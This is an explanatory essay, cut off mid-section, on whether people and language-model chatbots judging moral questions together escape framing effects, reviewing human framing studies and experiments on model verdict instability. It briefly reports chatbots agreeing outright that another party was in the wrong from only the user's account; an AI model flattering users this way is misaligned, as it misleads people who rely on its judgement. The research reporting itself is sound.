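# Human-AI collaboration in ethical judgement: why two framing-sensitive judges do not make a robust one

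## Framing, robustness and the argument in outline

Human-AI collaboration in ethical judgement means using an AI system to help settle a moral question. Most commonly, a person describes a situation to a chatbot built on a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text), reads the reply and then decides. An institution might instead combine the person's and the AI's opinions by a fixed rule, such as referring a case to a third party whenever they differ. People and language models both change their moral verdicts when a case is reworded but its facts stay the same, which casts doubt on the common expectation that the two together will judge better than either alone.

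### Who asks, and how often

Personal advice is a small part of chatbot use, but many people use chatbots. About half of US adults now do, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) is the most detailed count of requests for advice. Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations with its Claude chatbot from March and April 2026, removed repeat users, and ran a classifier over the remaining 639,000 or so to find people asking what they should do, typically in the form "Should I…?". About 38,000 conversations qualified, or 6%. Anthropic sorted these under nine subject headings. Health, careers, relationships and money made up 76% of the total, and ethics shared the rest with four other headings. These figures probably understate the moral content, because Anthropic filed each conversation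 under its most prominent topic. Someone who asks whether to tell a friend about a partner's affair, for example, is likely to be counted under relationships.

Surveys of people give larger numbers than surveys of conversations. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of US adults online use language models for social, emotional or personal purposes, a category broad enough to include amusement. Of that group, 53% agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, or about 14% of all US adults online. Among the 121 participants in the experiment in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% asked a chatbot about personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week and 12% never did. But these participants were heavy users, and 43% of them opened a chatbot several times a day.

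In *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 US adults in 2025 specifically about moral advice. They focused more on who asks chatbots for it than on how many people do. People who were more religious asked more often, as did people who often sought moral advice elsewhere. The second finding suggests that a chatbot's opinion usually adds to those of friends and family rather than replacing them.

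The moral questions people bring to chatbots are mostly ordinary. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, drew a set of them, mainly from real ChatGPT transcripts, that includes whether friends may lie to each other. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes long real conversations in which users kept asking whether they were doing the right thing and adopted the AI's moral vocabulary. Chatbots rarely decline to answer. Ayad and Mitra (2026), in *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, sent 690 simulated requests for verdicts on everyday quarrels to four models, most of them small and all now dated, and recorded no refusals. Three of the models more often offered perspectives without an outright verdict. The fourth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, said who was in the wrong about 65% of the time.

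### One case and two ways of asking about it

The following case is invented. A ward manager in a hospital learns that a nurse on her team gave a patient the wrong dose of a medicine. The patient came to no harm and nobody else has noticed. The manager must decide whether to report the error. She types these facts into a chatbot and ends her message with one of two questions:

- "Should I report her?"
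- "Would it be wrong to stay silent?"

The facts and her options are the same either way. If "should" refers to a duty, the two questions must also have the same answer, because she has a duty to report exactly when silence would be wrong. But "Should I report her?" draws attention to the nurse and what a report might do to her, while the other question draws attention to the silence, which suggests a cover-up.

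A *frame* is one of several possible descriptions of a case that all state the same morally relevant facts. A *framing effect* is a change in judgement caused only by a change of frame. A *robust judgement* stays the same when only morally irrelevant features of the description change. The *joint judgement* is either the final judgement a person reaches after receiving an AI's advice or the result of combining the person's and the AI's judgements by a rule.

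These definitions depend on which features count as relevant, which is partly a moral question. Some cases are easy. If the manager adds that the nurse made two similar errors last month, a different verdict is a response to a new fact, not a framing effect. Ambiguous wording makes other cases harder. "Should" can mean "would it be better to", and someone who reads it that way can say without contradiction that she should report the error and that silence would not be wrong. Researchers have to rule out such differences in meaning before they can attribute a difference in answers to framing.

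In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tried to separate changes in framing from changes in substance. They had a language model rewrite 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten versions. Both found the core conflict intact in every one, and 94% passed all five of their checks. However, one type of rewriting added a sentence in which the narrator admits to having reacted this way before. A careful human judge might reasonably count that admission as evidence, so a verdict that changes in response to it is weaker proof of a framing effect than one that changes when the same story is switched from first to third person.

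### Noise, framing effects and stable errors

A judge can go wrong about the ward manager's case in three ways, and a single answer isn't enough to tell which. Suppose the manager could put the same description *d* to the same judge many times, with the judge remembering none of the earlier occasions, and let *p(d)* be the share of answers that favour reporting. Suppose also, for illustration, that reporting is right. The figures in the table are invented.

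| Fault | *p(d)* for "Should I report her?" | *p(d)* for "Would it be wrong to stay silent?" |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 60% | 60% |
| Framing effect | 20% | 90% |
| Stable error | 0% | 0% |

Noise is variation between answers to the same description. Language models show it because they usually choose each word by a weighted random draw. The noisy judge in the table gives the manager bad advice four times in ten, however the case is worded. If she asks often enough and follows the majority answer, she will reach the right verdict.

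A framing effect is a difference in *p(d)* between two descriptions of the same facts, and repeating a question does not reduce it. If the manager keeps asking "Should I report her?", she can become more certain that this judge's majority answer is no, but if she keeps asking the other question, she can become more certain that it is yes. She has to vary the wording to detect the effect.

Neither remedy corrects a stable error. A judge who believes that harmless mistakes never need reporting will give the same answer every time, however the question is worded. Only a reason or fact from outside can correct this belief, such as the point that a dose that harmed no one this time may harm the next patient.

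In experiments the practical problem is to keep noise from passing for a framing effect. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore began by measuring how often models disagree with themselves. Each of four models judged the unaltered dilemmas three times, and depending on the model the three verdicts failed to match in 4–13% of cases. For 200 of the dilemmas van Nuenen and Sachdeva also collected 15 verdicts per model and computed the normalised entropy,

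NE = −(1 / log *K*) · Σ *pₖ* log *pₖ*,

where *K* is the number of possible verdicts (five, from "narrator at fault" to "no verdict") and *pₖ* is the share of answers that gave verdict *k*. The measure is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they spread evenly over the five verdicts. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043 and DeepSeek V3 averaged 0.157.

Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is largely what that baseline noise alone would produce. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%, more than noise can explain. Rewording was also more likely to change a model's verdict on dilemmas where its verdict already varied between runs.

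The separation is harder with people, because nobody can answer the same question twice without remembering the first time. Experimenters usually give different wordings to different groups and compare the averages. This can show that wording shifts judgements in a population, but not which individuals would have answered differently under another wording.

### What robustness can and cannot guarantee

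A judge who is not robust cannot be reliable, and we can show this without knowing the right answer to any case. Suppose each case has exactly one correct verdict. If a judge gives different verdicts on two descriptions of the same facts, at least one verdict is wrong. So if the verdict changes in a share *f* of cases (the *flip rate*), the judge's error rate, averaged over the two descriptions, is at least *f*/2. A flip rate of 24.3% implies that at least 12% of the verdicts are wrong.

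The assumption that each dilemma has a single correct verdict can be challenged. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva themselves write that correctness is undefined in normative judgement, and some dilemmas may leave two courses of action equally acceptable. The arithmetic fails for those dilemmas, but sensitivity to framing is still a fault in the judge. If the ward manager may permissibly report or not report, the accurate advice is that she may do either. A judge that firmly tells her to report under one wording and firmly tells her not to under another misleads her both times about how settled the matter is, and lets her choice of words decide a question that the facts left open.

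A judge with a low flip rate, however, has only passed a test of consistency, and its verdicts may still be bad. A judge who thinks harmless mistakes never need reporting has a flip rate of zero, as does one who gives the same verdict on every case without reading it. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a paper on language models and moral argument, makes this point in its title.

### The premises

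The case against assuming that a person and an AI together will be robust has four premises:

1. People's moral judgements shift with wording.
2. So do those of AI systems.
3. Both usually work from the same wording, which is often the person's own.
4. The person who decides cannot reliably tell which of the two judgements is free of the wording's influence.

Therefore, combining the two judgements does not by itself give a robust outcome.

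Premises 1 and 2 are empirical generalisations from separate bodies of experiments on people and on models. They describe tendencies, since most verdicts stay the same when the wording changes. About three quarters did so even when van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the point of view. The premises need to be true only often enough that neither party can serve as a stable reference point for the other.

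Premise 3 describes how advice normally works. The chatbot has not met the nurse or read the patient's chart; it has only the manager's message. Anthropic noticed the consequence in its own data on relationship advice, where a common pattern was for Claude to agree outright that the other party was in the wrong based only on the user's account. The premise allows one wording to affect the person and the AI differently. Talk of staying silent might make the manager more inclined to report but have no effect on the model, or make the model less inclined to recommend reporting. Sharing a wording still removes a reason to treat their agreement as that of two independent witnesses.

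Premise 4 is needed because the manager could otherwise adopt the chatbot's verdict whenever she saw that it was robust and her own was not, and the joint judgement would then be robust too. She cannot tell from a verdict alone what produced it. If both of them favour reporting, the agreement looks the same to her whether the facts or the phrase "stay silent" produced it, and if they disagree, she still has to decide whom to believe. The chatbot's reasons may not help her much, since *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which the advice influenced users' judgements whether or not an argument came with it. The premise could become false, for instance if the manager saw the chatbot's answers to both of her questions side by side.

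The conclusion includes the words "by itself" for that reason. Combining judgements does not guarantee robustness, though some ways of combining them may achieve it. Combining judgements can still be useful. The chatbot might tell the manager to check whether her hospital requires a report of every medication error, harmful or not, and the answer could settle the matter under any wording. Pairs can also cancel some of each other's noise, and under certain conditions they show complementarity, meaning that they do better than either member alone.

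A joint judgement can become a good deal more accurate and stay just as sensitive to wording. Suppose, again with invented figures, that people judging alone are right 70% of the time under one wording and 50% under another, and that with an AI's advice they are right 80% and 60% of the time. The advice adds ten points under each wording, so the gap between them is still twenty points.

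## How wording changes people's moral judgements

The best-known evidence for the first premise comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981). In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, they asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another group of 155 read the same outcomes described as deaths.

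| Option | Described as lives saved | Chose it | Described as deaths | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 200 people will be saved | 72% | 400 people will die | 22% |
| Risky | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that none are | 28% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die, so each row describes the same outcome twice. Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal by supposing that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life saved or lost matters less to them than the one before. The word "saved" makes 600 deaths the reference point, so saving 200 people feels more than a third as good as saving 600, and the certain option looks better. The word "die" makes no deaths the reference point, so losing 400 people feels more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, and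 the gamble looks better. They found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

Later experiments found smaller effects on average. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, all comparing a positive description of a moral case with an equivalent negative one. They measured the effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the spread of answers within the groups. Experiments that gave each wording to a different group averaged *d* = 0.50, compared with about 1.2 for the original disease problem. By a standard conversion, 0.50 is equivalent to 61% of people approving of an option under one wording and 39% under the other.

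Even 0.50 is probably too high, because small studies with weak effects were missing from the published record and many results were right at the threshold of statistical significance. When McDonald and colleagues estimated what the missing studies would have shown, the average fell to 0.22, or roughly 55% against 45%. Most of the evidence also concerns one kind of case. Of 243 effect sizes in one of their comparisons, 116 came from the original disease problem, 91 from variants of it, and only 36 from all other moral questions.

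### Trolleys and philosophers

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, described dilemmas like this to half of a sample in terms of killing and to the other half in terms of saving, though the outcomes of each dilemma were the same in both versions. More people agreed to divert the trolley when this was described as saving the five than when it was described as killing the one. Another study in the paper varied the order of the dilemmas, and the strength of the effects depended on which dilemmas people saw.

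Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which professional philosophers read a pair of cases changed their judgements about as much as it changed other people's, even though many philosophers discuss such cases for a living. One pair compared taking a life jacket from a drowning person with failing to offer one's own. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, tabulated the results. Among people with doctorates in ethics, 38% rated the two equally bad when they read about the taking first, compared with 17% when they read about the failure to offer first. The shift was smaller among people outside universities, from 44% to 33%. On a similar pair about oxygen, though, the ethicists showed no significant shift.

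Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tried to eliminate the effect. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they gave versions of the disease problem to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. On the first such problem they saw, 79% of the philosophers chose the risky option when the wording was about deaths and 32% when it was about lives saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

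Half of the participants were told to weigh arguments on both sides and consider other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before the question appeared. They took nearly twice as long to answer as the other participants but showed framing effects of the same size. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who knew the research on framing, claimed expertise in it, or said they already had a stable opinion. These subgroups were small, so a modest reduction could have gone unnoticed, but a large one would probably have shown up.

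### How many people change their answer

Group averages do not show how many people's judgements the framing changed. Demaree-Cotton proposed estimating this by subtracting the percentage who gave a judgement under one framing from the percentage who gave it under the other. She applied this to an experiment by Haidt and Baron about a man who lies to sell a defective car. When people judged the lie to a stranger before the lie to a friend, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse, compared with 66% in the reverse order. By her estimate, a randomly chosen participant therefore had a 22% chance of answering differently in the other order.

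The method assumes that nobody moves against the trend. Let *x* be the share of people who give a certain answer under one wording and *y* the share who give it under the other. If some people move each way, their changes partly cancel in the averages, and the share who change can lie anywhere between

|*x* − *y*| and the smaller of *x* + *y* and 2 − *x* − *y*.

Demaree-Cotton's figure is the lower limit on the share of people whose moral judgement changes with the wording. The upper limit assumes that as few people as possible gave the same answer to both wordings.

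| Experiment | Answer counted | Share under each version | Share of people who would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, students | Risky option | 28% / 78% | 50–94% |
| Schwitzgebel and Cushman, philosophers | Risky option | 32% / 79% | 47–89% |
| Schwitzgebel and Cushman, other academics | Risky option | 43% / 83% | 40–74% |
| Haidt and Baron | Worse to lie to a friend | 88% / 66% | 22–46% |

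The same change in wording can move different groups' moral judgements in opposite directions. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral Intuitions*, asked whether someone is morally obliged to shoot one captive to save the others. When the person holding the gun was "you", 19% of non-philosophers said yes, and when it was "Jim", 53% did. Philosophers moved the other way, from 36% to 9%. In a group with equal numbers of each, the average would hardly change (27.5% against 31%), even though at least three in ten people would answer the two versions differently.

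Having the same people judge both versions shows directly how many of them change their judgement. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing effect and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements. Only 19 of the 109 articles that McDonald and colleagues pooled used this design. Their average effect was *d* = 0.67, but this is not comparable with the 0.50 from separate groups because it was calculated by dividing by the spread in individuals' changes.

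People asked the same question twice in different wordings may notice the resemblance and answer consistently for the sake of it. In the 2015 study, participants who saw a disease-type problem after a similar one with the opposite wording split more evenly than those who saw it first. A long gap between the two questions makes the resemblance harder to notice, but people may then change their minds for reasons unrelated to wording. Researchers need to know how often this happens, which is one reason Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) tracked judgements of sacrificial dilemmas over time in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*.

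### Do framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable?

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher at Duke University and a co-author of several of these studies, has used framing effects against moral intuitionism. Intuitionists hold that some moral beliefs are justified without support from any other belief. Demaree-Cotton sets out the argument he gave in 2008, which runs as follows:

1. If our moral intuitions arise in circumstances where they are unreliable, and we ought to know this, they are not justified without confirmation by inference.
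2. Wherever framing effects influence an intuition, that intuition is unreliable.
3. Framing effects influence people's moral intuitions in many kinds of situation.
4. We ought to be aware of this influence.
5. So in such situations a moral intuition needs confirmation by inference before it is justified.

The conclusion is milder than general scepticism. On this view, a moral judgement can still be justified, but only if the person can support it with something besides the intuition itself.

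Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step but disputes the next two. She argues that every source of belief, including eyesight, produces some errors, so framing effects count against moral judgements only if they are sufficiently likely to decide what a person believes. She applied her subtraction method to the results of seven published papers and found that, where there was a significant effect, an average of 80% of judgements would have been the same under the other frame (range 60% to 96%). Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief with a 45% chance of error is unjustified. Demaree-Cotton argued that 80% is well above the 55% reliability this implies.

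Her average depends on which results she included. She left out results that were not significant, which lowers the average. She also left out the disease problem and the killing and saving study, because Tversky and Kahneman had asked which programme people favoured, and a preference need not be a moral judgement. That raises the average, since at most half of the students in the disease problem would have given the same answer under both wordings. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that choosing a course of action when other people's lives are at stake is a moral judgement. McDonald and colleagues also include the disease problem, and they reject her way of estimating the average because they think it hides differences between people.

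Another problem is that she compares the 80%, which measures stability, with a threshold for error. If 20% of judgements flip, at least 10% are wrong, by the earlier arithmetic, but the judgements that do not flip may be right or wrong. So framing effects of the size she reports cannot by themselves establish the 45% error rate that Sinnott-Armstrong's argument seems to require, nor can 80% stability establish that intuitions are 80% reliable.

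Framing may affect everyday moral judgements less or more than laboratory ones. Demaree-Cotton expects it to affect them less, because research outside ethics finds weaker framing effects on strongly held attitudes, and most experiments use strange dilemmas on which people have no settled view. She cites the "footbridge" version of the trolley problem, in which someone must push a man to his death to save five, as immune to order effects, though the larger 2015 study found a small one (*d* = 0.18, against 0.62 for diverting the trolley). But she also worries that several influences can act on one judgement outside the laboratory, and says that nobody had tested how frames combine. If three independent frames each had a 20% chance of deciding a verdict, the chance that at least one did would be 49%.

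Whether a person can tell which of her judgements are affected matters more than the averages both camps argue about. Suppose one in five of a hospital's thermometers is faulty. If the faulty ones are marked, the nurses can ignore them and trust the rest. If they are not, the nurses should check any important reading against another instrument, even though most of the readings are right. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake would be. McDonald, Yin and colleagues make the same point about moral judgement in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (2019). They argue that framing effects would be a problem even if the low estimates of their opponent, the philosopher Joshua May, were correct.

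Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, have a good answer to sweeping versions of the argument that wording effects discredit moral beliefs. They contend that any factor used to discredit moral beliefs wholesale will either not be a main basis for those beliefs or not make them unjustified. Wording, for example, is plainly not the main basis for most people's belief that torture is wrong. But this answer helps only with cases as clear as torture, and the ward manager's decision about whether to report a harmless error is not that clear. If she is like the philosophers who reported stable opinions but were swayed by wording as much as everyone else, her sense of certainty is also a poor guide to whether wording has affected her judgement.

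A modest version of the first premise therefore holds. Wording probably decides a minority of people's moral judgements, and more of them when the case is unfamiliar or finely balanced. People cannot easily tell which judgements were affected.

### Which differences are morally irrelevant

All of this assumes that the two versions of a case state the same relevant facts. In 2006, the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie challenged that assumption, arguing that logically equivalent descriptions can give a listener different information because speakers do not choose their words at random. People are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full, so a listener can reasonably take the phrase as evidence that it was. Similarly, a participant who reads that 200 people "will be saved" might take this as a hint that the programme is good, not knowing that the experimenter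 assigned the wording at random.

David Mandel has suggested a related explanation, that people read "200 people will be saved" as *at least* 200, and "400 people will die" as at least 400. If so, the certain option is better in the first version than in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results. People who know the research should realise that the numbers are exact, yet they showed effects of the usual size. If Mandel were right, the same wording should also have produced the same pattern whether a problem came first or second, and it did not. These replies count against Mandel's reading more than against the general idea that wording implicitly conveys information, which McDonald and colleagues say must be examined case by case.

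Leaked information can excuse a framing effect more easily in a listener than in a speaker. If the ward manager asks a colleague whether it would be wrong to "stay silent", the colleague can infer that she feels uneasy about saying nothing. The manager learns nothing new from her own wording, so if it changes her verdict, she cannot defend the change as a response to information.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends some framing effects on different grounds. In *Frame It Again* (2020) he discusses Agamemnon, the Greek king who must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail. Agamemnon would rather obey the goddess than fail his fleet, and would rather fail his fleet than murder his daughter, though he knows that obeying the goddess and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez thinks this can be rational, because each description brings out a real reason that the other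 leaves in the background. Similarly, one of the manager's two questions could bring out loyalty to the nurse, and the other the duty to be open about mistakes.

But Agamemnon knows both descriptions and struggles with the conflict between them, whereas most participants in framing experiments see only one and do not know that another would have changed their judgement. Bermúdez's argument gives the manager a reason to consider her case under several descriptions before she decides, but no reason to trust the verdict that one of them happened to produce.

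We can use these arguments to distinguish three kinds of change that researchers have all called framing. The first is pure rewording, such as replacing "save the five" with "kill the one", and it is the clearest example of an irrelevant difference. People in both groups know that five will live and one will die. Unless the wording gives them reason to expect a different outcome, a change of verdict is a fault in the judge.

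A change of order is harder to classify. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, point out that "order effect" can refer to the order of the facts within one case or the order of several cases. Neither order affects what is right in any of the cases, but reading one case can remind someone of a consideration that also applies to the next, and learning from a comparison isn't a mistake. *Moral preference reversals*, a set of six studies with 719 participants, found that comparison can reverse a ranking. People who rated two killings separately thought it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one indirectly to save a few. When they judged the two side by side, they thought the indirect killing was worse.

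A fairer test of order is whether people who have seen the same cases in different orders end up with the same view. In their 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman had philosophers judge a series of cases, then asked them about the doctrine of double effect, the principle that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. The doctrine was endorsed by 62% of those who saw the cases in one order and 46% of those who saw them in another. This gap did not reappear in their 2015 study, where the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference easily explained by chance. Order clearly affects the judgements people make as they work through the cases, but the evidence that it affects their final principles is weak.

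Changing the viewpoint can mean changing who acts or changing only who tells the story. Tobia and colleagues changed who acts by replacing "Jim" with "you". Sinnott-Armstrong treats this change as irrelevant. Demaree-Cotton disagrees, because people know things about their own motives and abilities, and about how a killing would affect them, that they do not know about Jim. She is right that such facts can matter morally, so a different answer here is weak evidence of a framing effect. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept the people and events fixed and changed only the narrator, by switching Reddit dilemmas from first to third person. A narrator's stake in the matter may be a reason to doubt the account, but it does not affect whether the conduct described was wrong. A judge who has been told to take the facts as given should therefore reach the same verdict whoever tells the story.

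## How wording changes language models' moral judgements

*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that GPT-4o, when asked 1,000 times in the same words for advice on whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, answered yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7%. Most of the other replies avoided a clear answer. At those rates, two identical requests would get different kinds of reply about two times in three. Tests of whether wording changes a model's moral judgements therefore need to repeat each prompt many times, or separately measure how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same.

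### The tendency to answer "no"

In the first study of *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 realistic dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. When costs and benefits conflicted with a moral rule, the models showed a stronger *omission bias*, a preference for not acting, and usually endorsed inaction. The models, all now dated, were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to the psychology news site PsyPost.

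A judge can prefer inaction under every wording, so omission bias is not a framing effect. The evidence about wording came from the second study, with 474 people, which varied the phrasing of the question but kept the physical action the same. Most of the models leaned towards "no" however the question was phrased, while people did not. A model with this bias might answer "no" when the ward manager asks "Should I report her?" and "no" again when she asks "Should I keep this to myself?", so its advice would depend on which question she typed.

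Cheung and colleagues found the same pattern in more everyday cases, and some evidence that both biases come from fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Cheung told the technology news site 404 Media that the bias towards "no" was surprising because people don't show it. Not all models showed it, since Cheung and colleagues made an exception for GPT-4o in an earlier version of the paper.

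A model may answer "no" because it rejects the proposal, because it favours the word "no", or because it favours whichever answer comes last in the prompt. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that comparing two opposite questions cannot separate these causes. To separate them, Huang sent 1.35 million requests to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in 23 configurations that differed in how much the model reasoned before answering. The requests concerned twenty established dilemmas, 18 of them in the main analysis. Huang kept the stories the same and varied only the form of the question and answer.

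Huang's basic tool is a pair of questions that differ in one irrelevant factor. Let *p₊* be the probability that the model favours a course of action when "yes" is the answer that favours it, and *p₋* the probability when "no" is. Then

*z* = *p₊* + *p₋* − 1 and *b* = *p₊* − *p₋*,

where *z* estimates the model's stance and *b* the pull of the answer's form. Suppose a model says yes to "Do you approve of reporting the nurse?" 20% of the time, and no to "Do you oppose reporting the nurse?" 80% of the time. It seems to be against reporting on the first question and for it on the second. Here *z* = 0, so the model has no stance, and *b* = −0.6, a strong pull towards "no". If it had also said yes to the first question 80% of the time, *z* would be 0.6 and *b* would be 0.

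Huang ran each pair once with "yes" listed before "no" and once with the order reversed. The average of the two values of *b* gives the effect of the word, and half the difference between them gives the effect of position. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, varying which label stood for which answer and which came first. If the model still leans towards affirming whatever the question proposes, neither the word nor the position can explain it. Huang calls this remaining preference *verdict attachment*.

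All these effects range from −1 to +1. In the table, negative values mean a pull towards "no" or the later option, and a positive verdict attachment means a pull towards affirming.

| Model | Effect of reversing the question ("yes" listed first) | Part due to the word | Part due to position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
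| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The two Claude models strongly favour "no", much as Cheung and colleagues would have predicted, but they favour the word and its place in the list rather than the rejection of proposals. GPT-5.6-Luna, a 2026 model, shows almost no effect when the question is reversed, yet has the largest verdict attachment of any model. These results are compatible if a tendency to affirm and a tendency to avoid the word "yes" roughly cancel out. Claude Sonnet 5, also from 2026, had verdict attachments of +0.26 and +0.32 in two configurations.

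Part of the original finding holds, because reversing a question does change some models' verdicts, in some cases by a great deal. But the size, source and even direction of the effect differ between models, so the idea of a general disposition to say no does not hold. Huang also reports that every configuration had at least one effect distinguishable from zero. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with about a dozen estimates per configuration and no correction for their number, chance alone could produce such an effect in nearly half of the configurations. Chance cannot, however, account for effects as large as those in the table.

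Huang also let most of the models choose between the two courses in their own words, and had other models record each choice. The models chose a course in 97.5% of replies, and their choices closely matched their stances on numerical rating scales (median correlation 0.87). This matters for the ward manager because she reads paragraphs rather than one-word answers. But Huang's prompts for free text set out both courses of action, whereas her own prompts may mention only one. The result shows that free text avoids distortions due to the form of the answer, but it doesn't show that free text removes the influence of a user's wording.

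### Retelling the same quarrel

Unlike Huang, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the stories themselves. They also separately changed the instructions for judging them. They used Reddit posts from January to March 2025 so that the models were less likely to have seen them in training. Four models judged posts rewritten in eleven ways, producing 129,156 judgements. The researchers counted a verdict as flipped if it differed from the majority of three verdicts on the original post.

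The table shows the share of verdicts that changed. The last three columns cover changes in how the model was asked. They are based on 100 unaltered posts per model, so differences of a few points in those columns mean little.

| Model | Three identical runs disagree | Trivial edits | Viewpoint rewritings | Explanation before verdict | Instructions moved | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
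| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% | 69% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the flips from trivial edits as mostly noise, but their measures of noise and of flips are not quite comparable. If a model gives its less usual verdict one time in ten, three runs will not all agree 27% of the time, but a single new verdict will differ from the majority of three only about 12% of the time. Noise alone should therefore cause fewer flips than the first column suggests, and GPT-4.1's flip rate is higher than even that column's figure. Trivial edits probably have a small effect of their own. The correction also further strengthens the case that the viewpoint rewritings have a real effect.

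It is less clear that viewpoint caused that effect. The viewpoint figures combine two rewritings of posts that were already in the first person. One kept the first person but removed the forum's language, so that a post ended with "Am I at fault?" instead of asking whether the writer was "the asshole". This alone changed 21.3% of verdicts. The other retold the story in the third person and changed 27.3%, so changing the narrator may add only about six points to the effect of removing the forum's language. The judging instructions also differed to suit each format. Some of the changed verdicts may be reasonable responses to a milder question, since a person can be at fault without behaving outrageously.

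Many flips would matter to the person asking, because they changed whether the narrator was to blame at all. Across all eleven rewritings, which include appeals such as claims that friends support the narrator, 12.4% of verdicts flipped, and 58% of those flips (about 7% of all verdicts) changed whether the narrator was to blame. The rest changed the verdict but not whether the narrator was to blame, for example from "the other party is at fault" to "nobody is". The share of flips that changed whether the narrator was to blame differed sharply between models, at 28% for GPT-4.1 and 78% for Qwen2.5.

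Changing how the model was asked had a larger effect than most changes to the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took a balanced sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts and presented each in three further ways. In the first, the model had to explain itself before giving a verdict. In the second, they moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where a developer tells a model how to behave. In the third, the model received only the story, without instructions. The verdicts matched across all three in 35.7% of cases.

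Most of that disagreement comes from the condition without instructions. Across the three formats that asked for a verdict from a fixed list, about 65% of verdicts on unaltered posts stayed the same. Without instructions, models gave no verdict on 21% of the unaltered posts and blamed the narrator in 9.2% of replies, compared with 38.2% in the standard format. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the replies as mostly supportive and practical. They had to sort these replies into five verdicts, and two human annotators who checked a sample agreed with each other only 66% of the time. The annotators agreed 89% of the time on the simpler question of whether a reply implicated the narrator. Some of the 55% flip rate between the standard format and no instructions therefore reflects the difficulty of assigning a verdict to a reply that may not contain one.

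This also explains why free text looked so stable in Huang's experiment and so unstable in this one. Huang's models had to choose between two stated courses of action, whereas Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's could respond to the story in any way, including by consoling its author. Ordinary users are often closer to the second situation. If the ward manager describes her problem without asking a precise question, whether she gets a judgement or sympathy depends partly on the chatbot's settings and tendencies.

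### Phrasings that are meant to be equivalent

Rewritten stories always leave some doubt about whether the facts stayed the same. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tried to avoid this doubt by keeping each story fixed and changing only a one-sentence proposal. In one story, a repairman who cannot afford surgery for his daughter could easily break into a store. The four proposals were that he should rob the store, that he should not rob it, that he should save his daughter even if this means robbing it, and that he should not save her if this means robbing it. They asked each of 23 models to agree or disagree with each proposal 30 times, for 14 such dilemmas.

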